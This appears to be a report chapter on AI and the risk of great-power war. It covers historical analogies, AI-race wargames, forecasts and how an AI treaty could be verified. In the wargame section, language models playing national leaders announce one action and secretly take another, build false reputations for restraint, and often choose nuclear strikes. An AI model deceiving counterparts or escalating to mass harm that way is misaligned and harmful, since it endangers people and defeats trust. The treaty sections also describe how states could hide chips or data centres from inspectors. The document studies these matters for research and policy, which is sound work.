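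Without inspections, it was also hard for honest members to prove they were complying. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were still running one. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would have similar secrets. Large AI projects are easier to find than biological laboratories, but only while they need huge numbers of chips.

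### What industrial power could and could not conquer

The Industrial Revolution gave Britain an economic lead that lasted for most of a century. It also helped Britain defeat countries that had not industrialised. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820, yet Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42 with steamships and better guns. Total output therefore mattered less than the ability to turn new technology into usable force. A country with a smaller economy but much better AI might have a similar advantage.

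Britain never gained the same power over its main European rivals. It fought Russia in the 1850s alongside France and the Ottoman Empire, and won only limited concessions. Even a country with little industry could sometimes resist. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, using modern rifles it had mostly bought abroad.

Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States with the machine designs memorized. By the 1890s both Germany and the United States were producing more steel than Britain.

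AI software is much easier to copy than a steelworks, so other countries might catch up with an AI leader faster than they did with industrial Britain. But Britain's rivals had decades. If an AI leader could gain a similar advantage in two or three years, a rival that learned quickly by nineteenth-century standards would still be too late. No industrial power of that period faced nuclear retaliation, so Britain's victory over China is a poor guide to what an AI leader could do to a nuclear power today.

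### Expectations of a short war

Leaders who start wars often believe that new technology will help them win quickly. According to Brookings, Germany's railways and weapons encouraged its leaders in 1914 to think they could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia, but the war lasted four years. In 1941 Hitler sent troops into the Soviet Union without winter coats because he expected a rapid victory. Supporters of air power thought that bombing would terrify civilians into surrender, but it failed to do that in Britain or Germany.

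We can't use these examples to estimate how often such predictions fail, because Brookings chose them as warnings. Quick victories do happen, as when Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and Israel won the 1967 war in six days. A list of wars also leaves out leaders who correctly expected a long war and decided not to fight.

In several of the failures, the attackers judged the opening battles well but misjudged what would follow. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks in 2003, then fought an insurgency for years. The 2026 war against Iran followed a similar pattern. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to select them, and the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran still used threats, mines and a few drones to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. According to Ferguson, the United States could not reopen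 it by force in early June without unacceptable losses. He thinks press reports exaggerated AI's contribution to the bombing but frightened America's rivals anyway.

Better AI might help leaders avoid these mistakes by warning them about the later stages of a war. But the attackers in 1941 and 2003 had some pessimistic advice and chose to believe the optimists.

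## Exercises, simulated crises and forecasts

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme, but researchers can ask people to play the decision-makers in a simulated crisis and watch what they do. Games can also help researchers study deterrence. When a country in a real crisis threatens a rival to deter an attack and none follows, outsiders seldom know whether the threat worked or the rival never meant to attack. In a game, as Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, researchers can see a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change course.

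### Games about the race to AGI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024, facilitators had run 43 games over four years. The game's developers then collected the facilitators' views on which strategies and storylines recurred.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the companies in these games generally ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers have grown more worried about this.

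These players did what the declining state does in the bargaining model. But "sometimes" could mean two of the 43 games or twenty of them, so we can't turn it into a probability. Facilitators may also remember a game that ended in war better than one that ended in dull negotiation.

Players also negotiated international agreements, which facilitators repeatedly saw come under strain. In one online game about AI strategy, the team playing Alphabet broke an American-led agreement by doing forbidden research, then announced it. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret. Dice should have settled whether it succeeded, but the move had surprised the facilitator. The facilitator's quick ruling could therefore have decided whether the agreement survived.

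RAND has built a game, Breakwater, specifically about preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game's designers want to learn when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme, how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Players have to decide whether to attack without knowing how close AGI is, a decision that Burdette and Demelash studied on paper.

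RAND published its paper in April 2026, soon after play began, and calls its findings so far "initial observations and hypotheses". That label is sensible because early plays can suggest why someone might attack but can't establish how often people would.

Breakwater's question about beliefs is the most useful one, because in the bargaining model the declining state's decision to attack depends heavily on what its leaders expect. Organisers could test whether real people behave this way by telling some teams that AGI is probably a year away and others that it is probably ten years away, while keeping everything else the same.

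In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the prisoner's dilemma model predicts. But people who already favour confrontation may be more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage, so the belief may not have caused their preference for a more aggressive response.

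RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a broader game, in which players act as national leaders who have to absorb AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Playing it could reveal reasons for restraint that a game about preventive attack would miss. For example, a government might be too busy with unemployment at home to start a war.

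### RAND's crisis exercises

Most of RAND's games about AGI belong to its "Day After" series. Players act as senior officials, discuss an invented crisis and recommend a response. By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. These took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 per run. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, but these included subjects as different as a surprise in cyberspace and energy on the Korean Peninsula. Reports on single scenarios cover far fewer runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four, in which players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council.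 *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten, with 119 participants.

The scenario closest to a great-power conflict involves sabotage. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games in which China exploits American anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, starting with an information campaign and moving on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough for the answer to be useful. Protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. Players also thought that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak.

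This supports Mueller's point that threats of punishment are hardest to use against attacks nobody can trace. It also shows how sabotage could begin without a clear opening strike. A government might see a fire at a data centre, a protest outside it and a break-in on its network, and not know whether these were one attack or three unrelated events.

The Day After exercises can't show how often such a crisis would lead to war or agreement. Players recommend what the American government should do, but the scenario sets China's behaviour, so no Chinese team can accept an offer, reject it or retaliate. Girven says the series is meant to improve preparedness, and the exercises are well suited to that. For example, players can discover that two agencies each expected the other to investigate an attack.

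### How far to trust games with human players

An organiser who runs a crisis game four times and sees no war has learned very little about the danger. If that kind of crisis would lead to war a quarter of the time, four runs would still have a 32 per cent chance of producing no war, and ten runs would have a 6 per cent chance.

More runs would reduce the role of chance, but they wouldn't make players behave like leaders. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. People who have set aside time for a crisis game probably want something to happen, while real leaders often delay or do nothing, and have to live with the results. Players' decisions also depend on their backgrounds and moods, and on the people who judge the outcome of each move.

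The organisers also choose the starting conditions. In one version of the AI Futures tabletop exercise, the American government is more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause development. In another version, China is the competent and worried country, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. If players reach an agreement more often in one version, we can learn what such a government might achieve, but not how likely we are to get one.

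Booth and Reddie address the problem of small samples by using games as experiments with many human players. They used an earlier game, SIGNAL, to study how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation. A newer one, Tantalus, lets them compare threats involving cyber, nuclear and conventional operations. With enough players, researchers can change one weapon or rule and measure the effect. A similar experiment on AI could vary how long a rival would need to copy a new system, which the growth and bargaining models suggest is important to whether the leader attacks.

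### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can repeat a game far more easily if language models play every role. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each run, eight copies of the same model led eight invented countries for 14 turns. All five models showed some tendency to escalate. Those models are now obsolete, and researchers could learn little about how rivals learn to interpret each other's actions from so few turns between copies of one model.

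*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to changes in the scenario.

Payne's own study used three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-tolerant leader. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side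 feared a first strike.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, to represent an accident, the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

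The table shows the share of plays in which each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model has 14 plays because it played both sides in the game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

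The bottom row counts one play by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

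### Deadlines and misread rivals

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one play out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the next-to-last turn, it announced an escalation but then did much less than it had said, and Gemini concluded that it tended to bluff. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. On the next-to-last turn of another game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

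A country that expects its rival to reach superintelligence by a certain date resembles a player who is losing as the deadline approaches. Its past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do in the last few months. Payne acknowledges, though, that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which might explain part of the change. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would test this.

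Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. GPT-5.2's two sides also rated each other as highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, and Claude's general aggressiveness explains the quick ending at least as well as its credibility does.

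### Would the models escalate if they were in charge?

Payne's results are direct evidence that these three models, given these instructions, would often use nuclear weapons. That is a reason for governments not to let such systems make decisions about force, and to be careful about asking them for advice. Payne says defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI as an aid to crisis decisions. A model advising a president might behave differently from one playing a president, so anyone planning to use a model as an adviser would need to test it in that role.

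Claude's record of no all-out wars in 14 plays offers limited reassurance, since a model that started one in a fifth of its plays would still have about a 4 per cent chance of matching it. The instructions also biased the results. The accident rule could only make actions more aggressive, whereas in a real crisis an order to attack might fail to arrive. Every game had at least one winner, and a last-minute nuclear strike could count as a knockout, so the tournament rewarded behaviour that might leave both countries in ruins in a real war.

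Some of the models' apparent personalities may come from the instructions too. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and a colleague found similar differences between companies' models across nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Anthropic's was flexible. So some tendencies may last from one generation of models to the next. But GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines shows that a cooperative record in one game doesn't guarantee restraint in another.

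### Does their play predict human leaders?

The case for using these games to predict human behavior is much weaker. Across the three models, 32 of the 42 plays involved the use of nuclear weapons, whereas human leaders have been through many crises since 1945 without using them. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were also less aggressive than the models tested there. That comparison is more informative because both groups faced the same crisis, although the experts had nothing at stake.

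Payne thinks the games support several theories about conflict between states. For example, in every game about a shift in power, the models argued for acting before the balance changed, which looks like the commitment problem. But the scenario text given to the rising power stated that its opportunity might not come again. Claude noted this in its reasoning, so the model may have been following a strong hint.

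A deeper problem with treating the models' reasoning as confirmation of a theory is that their training text almost certainly included discussions of Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and the other strategists whose ideas Payne was testing. A model that reasons like Schelling may be reproducing arguments from that text. A graduate student in a wargame may also be repeating Schelling, but researchers at least know that real leaders have bodies, families and voters, and can ask how those change the leaders' choices.

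Payne himself says simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. Until someone does that for crises over AGI, the best use of model-played games is probably to search for ways a crisis could go wrong. Researchers could run hundreds of variations cheaply, then give the surprising ones to human players.

### Forecasts of a major war

Researchers can also ask people how likely a war is. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2024 for *Global Foresight 2025*. About 40 per cent expected another world war, meaning a war among great powers on several fronts, by 2035.

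The 40 per cent is the share of respondents who predicted a war, not the probability they gave it. If each said yes only to something they thought more likely than not, none of the 357 would have predicted a war had they all put the chance at 45 per cent, and all of them would have at 55 per cent. A 40 per cent chance over ten years would be about 5 per cent a year, more than twice the rate at which great powers have fought each other over the last few centuries.

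Asking for probabilities avoids this difficulty. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. These figures don't measure the chance of a war between the United States and China, because they exclude a conventional war over Taiwan and could include a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

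The fivefold disagreement matters a great deal for policy, but waiting won't settle it. If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, the experts will have given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the superforecasters 99 per cent. Someone who initially thought both groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a comparable record on rare disasters decades away, especially ones involving a technology that doesn't exist yet.

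Neither survey question separates the effect of AI from everything else that could cause a war. To isolate that effect, forecasters would have to give two probabilities of a war between the United States and China by 2045, one assuming that AGI arrives before 2035 and one assuming that it doesn't. They would also need to agree on what counts as AGI.

Even then, the difference between the two answers wouldn't necessarily be the effect of AGI. A tense rivalry could make governments spend more on AI, bringing AGI sooner, and also make war more likely for reasons unrelated to AGI. It would be better to hold the arrival date fixed and ask forecasters how the chance of war changes if the leader is three months ahead instead of three years. That would test the point that the models of growth and bargaining depend on most, and forecasters who disagreed would at least have to explain why.

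## Could an AI treaty be verified?

How hard an AI treaty would be to verify depends on what it limits.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute | How many calculations each large training run uses, and that there are no secret runs |
| Chips | How many advanced chips exist, where they are and who uses them |
| Dangerous research | What the leading AI researchers are working on |
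| Military uses | What each AI system does inside a weapon or command post |

Training compute is the easiest to define because it is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a limit would not show that the limit made anyone safer. They divide verification into two jobs: checking that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and checking for undeclared data centres, where a secret project could go undetected even if inspectors did the first job perfectly.

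### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on whether its military and civilian versions look different and how widely armies and economies use it.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles: easiest to control | Warships and aircraft: inspectors can keep their distance |
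| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear technology: inspectors must come close, but learn little else | AI: inspectors must come close, and learn a great deal else |

An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or ships. But to tell whether an AI model is meant for logistics or for war, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal other military secrets. They conclude that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would not work for the most capable general-purpose models.

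Their argument is strongest against limits on military uses. A cap on training compute applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would need to count operations but not know their purpose. They might still see secrets while counting, but fewer than if they had to check what a model was used for.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military systems recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. They cite Cold War rockets as an example. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos for protection, while space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone with satellite pictures could tell the two apart.

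One proposal for AI is a cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would give military AI a cryptographic mark, run it on separate hardware, or require it to reach decisions in steps that people can follow. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join because governments are large customers and exclusion is expensive. American chemical firms, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

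A mark identifies only systems whose owners choose to mark them, so the cartel would still need audits to catch members that left their systems unmarked. Vaynman and Volpe also require that any secret lead be short and bring only a limited advantage, and that being first to AGI not let one state eliminate its rivals. These conditions rule out a decisive strategic advantage, so the cartel might moderate ordinary arms competition but would not hold in a race that either side expected to be decisive.

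### Counting and tracking chips

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because almost all depend on TSMC and ASML, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), governments could track every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, they could halt production at the few plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain. They assess only the engineering, however, and the American, Chinese and Taiwanese governments would still have to agree to the scheme.

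Chips already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The large data centres it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A cheating government could divert chips in transit or leave some of its existing stock off the register. It could also rent chips in another country. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such deals are legal under current American law. A register that listed those chips in Japan would be accurate but wouldn't show that a Chinese company was using them. A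 treaty would therefore also have to make cloud providers report their customers.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue disappears as data centres get smaller, measuring size in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Chips | Power | Cooling | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few buildings of its size |
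| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A 2025 test supports this pattern. The AI researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. But this was a single test on sites nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government might defeat the software by disguising a large one.

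Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, so inspectors would still have to visit the sites they identified. They would also need the records from utilities, and a cheating government could order the utilities not to cooperate.

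Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine the unusual option of hiding a site underwater. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which undersea cables can easily carry, and the sea would cool the chips. Sensors would probably not detect the warmer water except in shallow, calm places.

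Repairs would be the main obstacle to hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. Construction would also attract attention, since only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheating government would be more likely to put its data centre underground or disguise it as a factory.

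### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, the simplest method is to go inside. They could install cameras and power meters, examine the wiring and ask to see any training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often replace them. If inspectors still had doubts, the operator could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off. Inspection could therefore begin before anyone had perfected new devices, but it would expose more secrets than other methods would. A cheat could disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one, or do the forbidden work at a site the inspectors didn't know about.

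Monitoring devices could reduce the need for people on site. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds.

- Security features built into a chip could keep a tamper-proof record of what it computes.
- Taps on the network could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner declared.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity, while inspectors repeated parts of the declared work on computers they trusted.

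Inspectors can catch a false record of a training run by repeating a small part of the work. Suppose a developer divides the record into 10,000 pieces and falsifies 1 per cent of them. Inspectors who rerun 300 pieces chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece.

This wouldn't catch work that the developer left out of the record. Inspectors would therefore compare the site's measured power use with the power that the declared work should need. But if that comparison could be wrong by 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. An owner could exploit the margin by claiming that its chips ran less efficiently than they did.

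Baker and colleagues reported in July 2025 that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected that determined states could get around devices inside and outside the chips until research had progressed substantially. Features inside the chip could give the most accurate record, and some are already common because they protect customers' data. But Beijing would have to trust that American chip designers had not planted a hidden flaw that could falsify the record. Some external devices would work with existing chips, and experts from both countries could examine them together.

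A treaty could also restrict the links between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, but running an existing model for many users requires much less traffic between chips, so slow links would hamper training while still allowing people to use existing models. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such restrictions. Inspectors could check cables and switches with today's methods, but limits built into the chips would need new designs. A cheat could secretly add faster connections or use training methods that need less communication. Those methods are improving, so a limit that stops large-scale training today might not stop it in a few years.

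### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that no satellite would find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. The programmes' value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person on a project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 92 per cent for a project of 500 people and 22 per cent for a project of 50.

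The real chances of detection could be much lower, because a government would pick loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years despite its huge staff. AI could make such secrets easier to keep by doing work that now needs hundreds of engineers. Interviews and spying would help, but inspectors can't always tell when someone is lying, and one government may not believe evidence from another government's spies.

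### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had learned to make it safe.

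The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing models.

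Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a typical training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but take about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

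Governments would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would amount to a preventive attack on a nuclear power, which the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Scher and colleagues reply to several objections.

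Supporters of an early limit on AI training argue that governments that wait may act too late, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, a treaty would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more intrusive inspection.

*Banning research is wrong in principle.* They dislike the ban too, but think it is necessary because better algorithms could make up for the limit on computing power. The ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can have a valuable idea without using a monitored chip.

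*Monitoring would give governments too much power.* They admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think it would be worse if a company built superintelligence first, because perhaps as few as ten people would then control it. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon.

Proponents of chip tracking argue that old chips are worth tracking even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A million missing chips would be as useful to a cheat in a world with 100 million chips as in one with 20 million.

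*A country could leave the treaty and start training at once*, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the weaker version to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make agreement more likely, although it worsens what bargaining models call the commitment problem.

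*No government would sign.* Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They also cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Signing a statement requires very little, so it doesn't show that voters would accept the economic losses from a halt.

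### How a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. A fixed cap on operations would then allow 27 times as much effective training after three years (3 × 3 × 3). If the number fell to a sixth each year, the cap would allow 216 times as much.

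The treaty's lower threshold is a hundredth of its upper one. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the monitoring threshold after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Sudden advances could shorten both periods. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

Governments could lower the cap each year, but they would then have to monitor smaller groups of chips. The research ban is instead meant to slow the gains that weaken a fixed cap. If it cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a fixed cap would allow about 58 times as much effective training after ten years, compared with about 59,000 times without the ban. A fairly successful ban would therefore help a lot, but it would not keep a fixed cap effective for decades.

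### How much a cheater would have to hide

About 80 H100s running for a year could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and they would use so little power that satellite images and electricity records would almost certainly not reveal them. Failing to detect them would matter little at first, because larger models already exist, and a government that wanted a decisive lead would presumably need far more chips. Other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 80,000 H100s running for a year. A higher limit is easier to verify but permits more dangerous models.

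Nobody knows whether 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train a dangerous model. If it were, a cheater would have to hide fewer chips as algorithms improved.

| Years from now | Chips needed if algorithms improve threefold a year | Chips needed if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 27,000 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 8,900 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 370 |

Three years is a short time to build a monitoring system. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin soon after governments agreed to them, and inspections could begin once governments had trained enough inspectors. Monitoring features inside chips would take longer, because engineers would have to finish and test the designs before manufacturers could adopt them. New generations of AI chips appear every 12 to 18 months, so even a finished design would probably take about that long to reach customers, and older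 chips would stay in use for years afterwards.

A few thousand hidden chips could not run the millions of AI researchers in some growth models. But a government could train an AI system in secret, then abandon the treaty and run copies of the system on every chip it owned. Its rivals would have to find the hidden site before training finished. After three years of threefold improvement, that site would draw about 3 megawatts, roughly as much as the largest data centre that Clymer's software missed.

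## Could AI itself make agreements credible?

Rival governments might use advanced AI to make promises that the other side can believe. Foreign inspectors can't examine a president's intentions, and a president can't bind his successor. But AI is software, so two governments might be able to study the same system, test it millions of times and keep a copy to check later whether the system has changed. Proposals use these properties in four ways, each to address a different obstacle to peace.

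| Use of AI | Obstacle it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts that both sides trust | Disagreement about who would win a war | The stronger side can still break its promises later |
| Inspectors that see secrets but report only compliance | Fear that inspection will expose secrets | Someone still has to punish a cheat |
| Military AI that refuses to break a treaty | The stronger side's ability to break its promises | Leaders may have other weapons, or other AI |
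| A successor system that both sides build | The shift in power itself | The machines must sit on somebody's territory |

Carl Shulman has worked on these ideas for longer than almost anyone. His early work on arms control suggested lie detection and other new kinds of transparency. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI's main military effect would be much faster invention, because a country slightly behind in drones could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. If so, a treaty has to restrain the AI that designs weapons as well as the AI that fires them. In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described how rivals might come to trust each other's AI and why this is hard at first.

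### Forecasts that both sides believe

A developer can train a model on text written up to 2021, ask it what happened in 2022, and reward accurate answers. Shulman expects models trained this way to become much better forecasters than people. He also expects models from different countries to agree if their developers train them for accuracy and use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to find out what the models represent as true. He compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived. If American and Chinese models made the same forecast, neither government could easily dismiss it as propaganda.

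Such a forecast could make a deal possible in Fearon's $100 example, where no split satisfies both sides because each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If both accept a forecast that gives one side a 60 per cent chance, war is worth $40 to that side and $20 to the other, so both would prefer any split that gives the first side between $40 and $80 to fighting.

But war is hard for a model to learn to forecast. A model can train on the careers of a million workers, whose lives are largely independent of each other, but there is only one history of relations between great powers. Shulman points out that training a model to predict the 2008 recession also reveals part of the answer to questions about unemployment that year. A model with an excellent record of forecasting harvests and elections might therefore still be untested on a war between nuclear powers.

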